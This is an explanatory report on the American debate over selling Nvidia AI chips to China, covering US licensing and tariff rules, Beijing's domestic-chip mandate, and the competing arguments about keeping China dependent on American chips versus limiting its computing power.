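# Does China's domestic-chip policy undercut selling it Nvidia chips? The American debate

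## What Washington allowed and what Beijing restricted, 2022 to 2026

Since 2025 the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, while the Chinese government has told many buyers to use domestic ones. American policymakers disagree about whether Beijing's policy defeats the purpose of selling the chips.

### The chips and the software

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that the world's AI companies use to train and run their models. These chips are built to do very many multiplications at once. Training a model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its answers improve. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips per user, but every request requires new computation.

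Two figures largely determine what a chip is good for. Training depends mostly on processing performance, the speed at which the chip does arithmetic. Running a chatbot depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip moves numbers from memory to the processor, because it has to reread the model's numbers for each fragment of text it produces. US export rules express processing performance as "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The figures below are based on Nvidia's specifications.

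| Chip | Generation | Processing performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, weakened for China | about 2,400 | 4,000 |
| H200 | Hopper | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| B200 | Blackwell | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

The H200 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20 but has only a fifth more memory bandwidth. The H20 is therefore decent for running models but poor for training them, and a Chinese company that moves from the H20 to the H200 gains mainly in training. The B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, has more than twice the H200's processing performance. Washington has not allowed Nvidia to sell it in China.

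Buyers also care about software. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and engineers have written many tools and a large amount of code for it since the late 2000s. That code does not run unmodified on chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker. A company that switches has to rewrite or translate the code, retune it for the new hardware and retrain its engineers. Economists use the term lock-in when a buyer stays with a supplier because leaving costs too much.

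### The H20: banned, released and refused

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. The controls covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, including Nvidia's best at the time, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with versions with slower links. A year later BIS extended the controls to those versions by setting its main limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, regardless of link speed. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below that limit.

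In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence. Nvidia disclosed this in a stock-market filing and said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement stopped sales. In July the administration reversed itself, and Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. President Donald Trump confirmed in August that in return Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that its American rival AMD would do the same for a comparable chip. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation to put this arrangement into law.

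By then Beijing was discouraging the purchases that Washington had just allowed. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any "backdoor". Accounts of what followed rely mostly on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had advised companies against using the H20, especially for government-related work, and The Information reported that regulators had told large technology firms to suspend their orders. The Financial Times linked the pressure to Chinese anger at a remark by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

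The same month, the South China Morning Post reported that publicly owned data centres across China had to take at least half of their chips from domestic makers. That report, too, relied on unnamed sources, but a published Shanghai guideline from 2024 had already set 50% as a target for the city's computing centres. Such a quota still left room for Nvidia in the other half.

### The mandate and the private buyers

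Stricter guidance replaced the quota in the autumn. On 5 November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding may use only Chinese-made AI chips, a rule this report calls the domestic-chip mandate. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed, or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. Reuters cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and could not establish whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces. Beijing has not published the text, so its exact wording and any exceptions are not publicly known.

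The mandate applies to state-funded projects. As reported, it does not cover data centres that Nvidia's most important Chinese customers, such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, build with their own money. Beijing restricts their purchases of Nvidia chips separately, through meetings with regulators, advice to suspend orders and customs decisions. Most of these measures are also unpublished.

The mandate closes one part of the market to foreign suppliers for as long as it is in force. Officials can relax their instructions to private companies when Chinese chips run short and tighten them again when domestic makers need customers. In practice, it may be unclear which restriction applies to a company. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state money in Chinese AI data centres since 2021, and a private company that accepts a local subsidy could fall under the mandate, depending on how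 officials interpret "any state funding".

### The H200 and its two gates

On 8 December 2025, a month after the mandate became known, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much better chip, the H200, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The offer also covered AMD's MI325X, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, its default had been to refuse a licence. Since 15 January it has reviewed applications case by case, provided that the chip was already on sale in the United States and stays below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 GB per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 is within both limits, but the B200 exceeds them.

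To get this treatment, an exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay in their orders, that chip factories will not divert capacity from those customers, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States. (The GAIN AI Act, a bill in Congress, also aimed to put American buyers first.) The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample of each shipment there before the chips leave for China. BIS and the other reviewing agencies can still refuse a licence to an exporter who meets every condition.

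The 25% charge comes from a proclamation Trump issued on 14 January, not from the BIS rule. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), legally imposes a tariff on imports into the United States. H200s bound for China incur the tariff because they are made in Asia and have to enter the United States for the laboratory test. Chips that stay for use in American data centres, research, repairs or the public sector are exempt. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

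White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the tariff applies only to chips in two narrow performance bands. One band, from 14,000 to 17,500 TPP with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB per second, covers the H200, and the other covers the MI325X. Trump had announced a fee as a condition of selling to China, and the administration probably imposed it indirectly, through this tariff, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

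U.S. approval apparently depended on more than meeting the written terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Beijing also restricted purchases. The week the BIS rule came out, Reuters reported, again citing unnamed people, that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let the H200 in, and that the government had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Beijing loosened these restrictions in the summer. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) relayed a report that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek to expect permission for limited purchases. Each company had to apply, stating how many chips it wanted and why, and the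 total might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while the government kept its goal of self-sufficiency. The terms fit that reading, since they commit Beijing only to the applications it approves.

The first chips arrived in August, about 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* identified the location as Hong Kong, which it said lacks the power to run the chips.

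The American rules may explain the choice of Hong Kong. Beijing treats it as outside the mainland, but BIS counts it as part of China, so the case-by-case policy of January applies there. The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them abroad. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence since November 2023 to receive advanced chips at its own sites in other countries, a requirement that BIS restated in guidance of 31 May 2026. This requirement did not cover renting, a gap that the law firm Wiley traces, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, to a 2009 BIS opinion. The opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, held that supplying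 computing power over a network fell outside the export regulations. A Malaysian operator could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips, including Blackwell, and let a Chinese developer train models on them without this legally counting as an export to China.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule to close much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. A data-centre operator that already has the chips also needs a licence to take on such customers. Systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops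 and social media are exempt.

The threshold for "significant" is an aggregate of 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At the ratings above, that is roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s, far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several sites, because data centres that share workloads as one system count together towards the threshold.

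The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Unusually, BIS stated that it had not written the rule itself: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI.)

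Under the BIS text, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, on 19 November. It allows 90 days, until 17 February 2027, for data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on that scale and want to continue. Press accounts described the timing differently. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that the rule took effect immediately, on 16 November. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending or ongoing sales had 90 days to obtain licences.

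BIS's summary of the rule mentions no change to the January terms for the H200. A Chinese company can still seek approval from both governments to own H200s in China, while the Blackwell chips it may have been renting in Malaysia now require a licence from Washington alone.

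## The argument for selling: keeping China dependent on American chips

The case for selling China the H200 came largely from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, reported that Huang had mostly persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling less powerful chips serves national security by keeping China dependent on the United States and stopping it from developing alternatives. Besides Huang and Lutnick, supporters of this argument include David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

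Their argument has five steps:

1. The United States lets China buy a chip that is slightly better than the best Chinese one but worse than Nvidia's best.
2. Chinese developers buy it and keep writing their software for CUDA.
3. Their money goes to Nvidia instead of Huawei.
4. With less revenue and fewer users, Huawei improves more slowly and has less to sell abroad.
5. American companies keep their lead in the world market, and Washington keeps some leverage over China.

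### How supporters make the case

Lutnick explained the plan on CNBC on 15 July 2025, just after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume. Quartz quoted him as saying that China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, so the United States had to stay "one step ahead of what they can build". According to Rabello (2025) in *Lutnick*, the aim was to sell enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". That stack consists of US chips and the software, models and cloud services that run on them. Lutnick called the H20 only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip.

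On CNBC the same day, Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said he wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei, Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. He gave a fuller version in a December radio interview, The Hugh Hewitt Show's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025). Sacks said that China has several hundred thousand AI developers, and that they would rather use Nvidia's tools but will start writing software for Huawei's chips if Washington forces them to switch. This matters because of a network effect, in which each program or tool written for a platform makes it more useful to other developers.

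Sacks also argued that if Huawei has China, the world's second-largest chip market, to itself, it can use the revenue to expand production and then export cheap chips all over the world. He judged the outcome by market share, arguing that the companies with the biggest ecosystems win technology races, and warned that the whole world could end up using Chinese technology.

ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* explains that Nvidia's CUDA software directly supports PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the frameworks in which most developers write AI models. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, directly supports Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. Developers who have done the work of switching once may not want to switch back. If so, Nvidia could permanently lose its Chinese customers after they spend a few years without its chips. ITIF adds that revenue from China pays for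 research on Nvidia's next chips.

These accounts don't adequately support two steps in the argument. A sale to a Chinese company takes revenue from Huawei only if that company would otherwise have bought Huawei's chips. If Huawei has already sold everything it can make, it loses no revenue. A larger share of the chip market also doesn't necessarily help the rest of the American AI industry. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that it would probably hurt the industry by increasing competition for American companies that sell models and applications. A Chinese developer with more Nvidia chips can train better models and serve more customers.

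### The sliding scale

Chinese chips keep improving, so Washington would have to keep raising the performance of the chips it allows Nvidia to sell. *Back to the Future*, the New York research firm Rhodium Group's analysis of the H20 decision, calls this a "sliding scale" and contrasts it with the Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" policy, which tried to hold China at a fixed level of performance while American chips moved ahead.

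In his interview, Lutnick said the US should sell China only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and stay one step ahead of China's best. One chip can satisfy both rules only while Chinese makers are far behind. As they catch up, staying ahead of them means selling something closer to Nvidia's best. Trump moved in that direction five months after the interview, when he replaced the H20 offer with the much faster H200. The BIS rule of January 2026 sets a fixed ceiling, which officials would have to raise to keep pace with Huawei.

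Rhodium pointed out that if Washington allows the sale of a better Nvidia chip each time Huawei advances, supporting Huawei gets China both a better domestic chip and access to a better American one. A policy meant to weaken China's interest in its own chips would then give Beijing another reason to subsidise them.

It is also hard to say which chip is one step ahead. ITIF agrees that Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 910C, is inferior to Nvidia's, but points out that Huawei competes with whole systems. Its CloudMatrix links 384 of these chips to rival an Nvidia system with 72 Blackwell chips. Comparing single chips would therefore understate what Huawei can offer customers with enough space and electricity. Sacks conceded in the radio interview that the line between "leading" and "lagging" chips would always be open to debate.

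The sliding scale covers only finished chips. Rhodium expected the administration to keep its controls on chipmaking equipment, since the plan depends on Chinese chips remaining worse than the American ones on offer. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want those controls, because they restrict its main Chinese competitor.

### How strong is the lock-in?

In September 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, challenged the idea that CUDA could keep Chinese developers using Nvidia chips. Its essay, also published by Just Security as *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, accepts that expertise in Nvidia's software makes a company more likely to buy Nvidia again. But it compares AI chips to generators rather than to electricity from a utility. A utility controls the supply and price of power for as long as the customer stays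 connected. The maker of a generator has no say over what the owner powers with it, and the owner can later add or switch to another brand. Chinese developers can likewise use Nvidia chips today, run Chinese software on them and gradually bring in Chinese hardware.

The comparison leaves out how fast AI chips become outdated. A developer who wants to keep up has to buy again within a few years, and Washington can then block the sale. But this gives Washington leverage only if the developer still has no good alternative by then. Using the leverage also weakens it, because Chinese companies prepare for the next restriction. Rhodium noted that they had already learned to do this from three years of American restrictions.

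CNAS also pointed to American companies that had reduced their own dependence on Nvidia. Anthropic originally trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips but by then did most of its computing on other hardware, including Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Google DeepMind also relied on Nvidia for its early breakthroughs but now trains its Gemini models on TPUs. No government had told either company to switch. CNAS argued that if they could do it, Chinese companies with strong national incentives probably could too.

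A defender of the lock-in theory can reply that Anthropic and Google had good chips to move to. Chinese developers have had worse luck with theirs. Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* describes how DeepSeek delayed a model because of "persistent technical issues" in training it on Chinese chips, which had stability problems, slower connections between chips and inferior software. (Heritage, a conservative think tank, cites this as evidence that export controls work, and dismisses the idea of keeping China "hooked" as fanciful.)

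This reply is convincing for training, but only while Chinese chips remain so much worse. Slow connections between Huawei's chips are a hardware fault, so a company that stays with Nvidia because of them can leave once Huawei fixes them. Strict lock-in would keep the company with Nvidia even then, because of the cost of moving its software. DeepSeek's experience shows that leaving Nvidia was hard in 2025, but not how hard it would be if Huawei's hardware were as good.

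Huawei is also trying to make the move easier. Rhodium reported that the company was developing software to translate CUDA-based models to run on Ascend chips. Huawei had taken a similar approach with phones. Its HarmonyOS operating system first ran Android apps, which gave developers time to write native ones, and in 2024 Huawei launched a version of HarmonyOS without Android. Rhodium considered the technical obstacles substantial for CUDA, but noted that Beijing, Huawei and China's AI developers all had reasons to support the effort.

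The lock-in is already weaker for running finished models. According to the CNAS essay, DeepSeek still depended on American chips for training while adapting its models to run on Chinese ones. This is a problem for the dependence argument, because the H20 is mainly good for running models, where Chinese customers can switch most easily. The H200 is much better for training, where they need Nvidia most, but that also makes it more useful to China for building advanced models.

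### What Beijing's restrictions do to the argument

Even Chinese companies that strongly prefer CUDA can't buy Nvidia's chips if their government forbids it. Rhodium warned in July 2025 that the H20 decision assumed Beijing would let Chinese companies choose. It cited energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically barred data centres from installing the H20, although officials might not have enforced them.

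Lutnick's interview probably made Chinese officials less willing to tolerate the purchases. Tom's Hardware, relaying the Financial Times, reported that Chinese leaders found the remark about addiction "insulting". It also noted that the word has strong cultural associations in China, presumably with the nineteenth-century opium trade. But the remark can explain only the timing and perhaps the severity of Beijing's response, because the energy rules and Shanghai's 50% target for domestic chips date from 2024, before Lutnick took office.

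The domestic-chip mandate of November 2025 and the separate limits on private companies affect the five steps differently:

| Step | New state-funded data centres | Private companies that need permission |
|---|---|---|
| They buy the American chip | They may not | Only as many as Beijing approves |
| Developers stay on CUDA | They have to write for Chinese chips | They can, for work on imported chips |
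| Nvidia gets money that Huawei would have received | No | Only if the import replaces a Chinese chip |
| Huawei improves more slowly | No: it gains guaranteed customers | Slightly, if imports take some of its sales |
| Washington gains leverage | No | Some, mainly over training |

The argument therefore does not hold at all for state-funded data centres and holds only partly for companies such as ByteDance and Tencent, depending on which purchases Beijing approves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that China had signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei's products and let them buy foreign chips to cover what Chinese companies cannot produce. Imports on those terms would keep some developers on CUDA but take little revenue from Huawei. Beijing could also reduce these imports as domestic production grew, before dependence became a problem.

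The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in Chinese media and policy commentary over whether to buy the H200 for faster progress in AI or reject it to protect the supply of domestic alternatives. The limited permits of summer 2026 let Beijing pursue both goals.

Chinese developers could also stay on CUDA by renting Nvidia chips abroad. The American rule of November 2026 made this harder, so Washington itself has limited one source of the dependence Lutnick wanted.

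### How the camp adapted

On 3 December 2025, five days before Trump announced his approval of H200 sales to China, Huang told reporters at the Capitol that it was unclear whether China would accept the chip, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025).

Sacks acknowledged the problem within days of the approval. In Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), he said that China had worked out the American strategy and was rejecting the chip in favour of domestic ones. A longer version of the story from Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes him attributing this to a desire for "semiconductor independence". He was relying on a Financial Times report that Beijing planned to limit access through an approval process, and had no separate evidence of refused orders.

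In the radio interview a few days later, Sacks argued that the refusal supported the theory, because Beijing was keeping Nvidia out in the belief that its sales would hurt Huawei. This is a reasonable inference about what Chinese officials think, but it does not mean the policy would work, because officials who believe this will stop the sales before they do Huawei much harm. Sacks still thought it worthwhile to take whatever share of the market Nvidia could get.

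Beijing can accept only part of the offer, approving the purchases that help its AI developers most and blocking those that would compete with Huawei. This gives it much of the benefit of the chips with little of the dependence. It also weakens another possible defense of the offer, that it does no harm if China refuses because China then gets no more computing power than under a ban.

ITIF supported the H200 sales but argued that Washington's 25% fee undermined their purpose. If Nvidia passes the fee on, Huawei's chips become more attractive, and if Nvidia absorbs it, the company has less to spend on research. ITIF wrote that the administration should use trade negotiations to win American chipmakers access to the Chinese market instead of taking a share of the revenue.

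That advice at least addresses the right obstacle, because removing the fee would not help a company that Beijing forbids to buy the chips. But Washington had already given up some bargaining power. Carnegie noted that Trump secured a trade truce with China in October 2025 without offering chips, then approved the H200 six weeks later, apparently for nothing in return. Beijing would also have to give up a policy it regards as a matter of national security. Rhodium thought that keeping China dependent might have worked before the broad American controls of October 2022, but no longer would, because China now wants to avoid relying on its main rival for essential technology.

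ITIF has continued to oppose tighter controls. Its president argued against them again in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro 2026), after a report on hundreds of attempts by Chinese military bodies to acquire Nvidia chips strengthened calls for new restrictions.

Other opponents of tighter controls turned to the rest of the world. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) concluded in June that American companies would no longer dominate the Chinese chip market, but still had an advantage elsewhere that policymakers should not risk by trying to contain China. The Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026), published a day later, argued that America's lead depends on whether other countries keep building on its technology. Sacks had made a similar point when he warned about cheap Huawei exports.

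This fallback is more plausible than the original argument, because buyers in most other countries are free to choose Nvidia. But it does little to justify selling chips to China. Sales there would help American companies elsewhere mainly by reducing the revenue and scale Huawei needs to export, and the mandate already guarantees Huawei a large home market. The fallback is also compatible with withholding chips from China. Rhodium described a version of the freeze-in-place policy in which Washington would confine Huawei to China while American companies supplied everyone else.

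### The argument in late 2026

In November 2026, supporters of keeping China dependent on American chips came under pressure from a scandal over Huang's relationship with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of a chip-smuggling investigation. Sacks played down the spying allegations, according to Raw Story's *MS NOW's Scarborough blows his top on Trump AI advisor* (2026).

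By then Lutnick was resisting new controls for a different reason, the risk of Chinese retaliation. Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed sources, reported that at a White House meeting on 5 November Lutnick alone opposed action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He warned that it "will start a trade war with China". The dispute was over smuggling, not the licensed H200 sales. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied the part of the account that described a confrontation between Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Schifrin (2026), in *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, reported that Bessent then publicly criticised Lutnick for failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China.

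After the rule on overseas data centres came out, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) specified that he meant older Nvidia chips. He did not call for an end to H200 sales. The administration thus tightened its rules against diversion and kept its policy of selling China second-tier chips.

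Huang defended that policy to Congress in December. According to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he wrote to lawmakers that a complete ban would push China to expand its domestic industry and that the United States must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". Huang had earlier valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, so Nvidia has a large financial interest in the question. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) also reported a warning that American restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. But Beijing had already given Huawei a protected market, and lifting the American restrictions would not remove it.

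At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, senators also challenged the policy's aim. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that the AI race is "not simply about market share", the measure on which Sacks had based the case for selling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also wants to question Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

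## The argument for withholding: limiting China's total computing power

Members of Congress from both parties and several Washington think tanks opposed the sales because they expected them to strengthen Chinese AI without weakening Huawei. Their argument has three premises:

1. Computing power is the scarce input to AI in China, which has plenty of engineers, data and electricity.
2. Factory capacity and memory supply limit how many AI chips China makes, so more demand would not produce more chips.
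3. Beijing will see to it that Chinese companies buy every usable domestic chip, whatever Washington sells.

If these premises hold, Huawei sells its whole output either way, and each imported Nvidia chip comes on top of it.

### How much an imported chip adds

The dispute turns on the displacement share, the fraction of imported computing power that replaces Chinese-made chips instead of adding to them. A simple formula illustrates this:

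net gain to China = imports × (1 − displacement share)

Suppose China imports 1 million H200s. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the older H100, so this is about 1 million H100-equivalents, a common unit of computing power.

| Displacement share | Chinese-made computing power replaced | Net gain to China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | none |

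The domestic-chip mandate and the permits for private companies push the share towards 0, because they let Beijing keep imports out wherever a Huawei chip would suffice. Even without the mandate, the share would stay low as long as Chinese factories sell every chip they make, because another buyer would take any Chinese chip that ByteDance turned down. The argument therefore requires only one of these conditions, limited production or the mandate. If Huawei's output catches up with demand, Beijing can still reserve customers for it.

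The formula leaves out what happens to Huawei in later years. Lost sales leave Huawei with less money for research and factories, so China may make fewer chips later. But this effect also depends on the displacement share. At a share of 0.5, China gains 500,000 H100-equivalents and Huawei loses the same amount in sales, so each unit of lost sales would have to reduce later Chinese output by one unit to cancel the gain. At 0.1, each would have to reduce it by nine units. At 0, Huawei loses nothing, and the sale only helps China. Beijing can also make up for lost revenue with subsidies, which makes the larger reductions hard to believe.

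China's ban on the H20 is some evidence that the share is above 0. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reported that the ban gave "breathing room" to companies like Huawei, which would otherwise have had to compete with the chip. If Huawei could already sell everything it made, the ban would not have increased its current sales. Officials may have been protecting future sales, since chipmakers invest more readily when they are sure of customers, and Huawei's software improves as more developers use it. That explanation is compatible with a share of 0 today, but it implies that Nvidia's presence could hurt Huawei in the long run.

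### Estimates of the gain

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) the day before Trump approved H200 sales to China. It estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. The higher figure assumes that developers fully use the Blackwell chips' ability to calculate with four-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise. With unrestricted H200 sales, the estimated advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

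The low end depends on strong Chinese demand. IFP assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwells, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies. It noted that Beijing had not restricted the H200, but Chinese customs officials blocked the chip the following month. The estimate of 1.2 is therefore based on more sales than either government has allowed.

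IFP's comparison of the chips depends less on such assumptions. IFP calculated that a Chinese company could build an H200 training cluster as powerful as an American Blackwell cluster by spending about 50% more. Selling only second-tier chips therefore offers limited protection, because a buyer can make up for their lower performance by buying more. IFP also warned that the two generations compete for much of the same memory and factory capacity, so making H200s for China could leave American customers with fewer Blackwells.

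Opponents of the sales often cite Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), to argue that China can't make enough chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he compared Nvidia's production with two scenarios for Huawei's. The median scenario follows the high end of public estimates for 2025, and the high scenario doubles it.

| Year | Huawei chips, median | Huawei chips, high | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high scenario |
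|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | about 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | about 2% |

Huawei's share falls even as its output doubles each year, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Under Huawei's own plans, its 2026 chips would have less processing performance than the Ascend 910C it already sold. McGuire suspected that SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, was struggling to make good chips in large numbers without the foreign equipment it cannot buy because of export controls.

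Memory is another bottleneck. McGuire cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million AI processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. More orders from Chinese companies would not have solved that problem.

McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in a single year until at least 2028 or 2029. His figures also imply a ceiling on the displacement share. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, so the million Huawei chips in the median scenario for 2026 equal at most roughly 600,000 H100s. Even if Huawei lost every sale, the displacement share would be at most 0.6 for 1 million H200s and 0.2 for 3 million. Counting smaller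 Chinese chipmakers would raise both ceilings somewhat.

These forecasts date from December 2025, when Chinese production was growing quickly. IFP itself cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many Huawei AI dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. That would still leave China far behind, but the limit on its output is not permanent.

Huang disputes that China is so short of computing power. In a podcast interview in April 2026, he argued that China has abundant energy and can meet its needs by making and using more of its less advanced chips (Croucher, 2026, *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*). Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips cheaper to run, but it doesn't help SMIC produce them. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, McGuire noted that both DeepSeek's chief executive and China's premier, Li Qiang, had called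 the shortage of American chips the country's biggest constraint in AI.

### Quantity

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, then at the Carnegie Endowment, took a position between the two camps in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (2025). Phillips-Robins accepted that the H200 would help Chinese developers but argued that the number of chips sold mattered far more than which model they were. Several million could upend the AI race, while a couple of hundred thousand would help the companies that got them but probably leave the United States with a large advantage.

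He expected the administration could control the number because it had kept the licence requirement. The Commerce Department can set how many chips a licence covers and when it expires, and can revoke the licence. Trump had promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates millions of chips in May 2025, but six months later the department had approved only 35,000.

Phillips-Robins also identified a form of displacement that the formula doesn't count. Chinese developers already smuggled in Nvidia chips or rented them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. If legal sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, he wrote, many of the chips sold would replace these. If 1 million H200s replaced 300,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled or rented chips and no Huawei chips, for example, China would gain 700,000. This displacement makes small sales less dangerous, but it doesn't make them better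 at creating dependence, because Huawei still loses nothing.

Washington's limits allowed more than the small number of chips he hoped for. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that the cap in the January 2026 rule allowed about 890,000 chips. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported that BIS had approved almost as many by May. Beijing reportedly plans to admit fewer than 200,000, which would be a tighter limit, but it can raise that figure whenever it wants more chips, up to the number Washington has licensed.

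Phillips-Robins thought even small sales hurt the United States diplomatically. Washington had asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up Chinese business for the sake of technology controls, and they might now ask why they should. Dutch cooperation is especially important because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that China needs to produce advanced chips. He argued that if Washington wants Nvidia to take customers from Huawei, selling chips will work best alongside tougher limits on that equipment.

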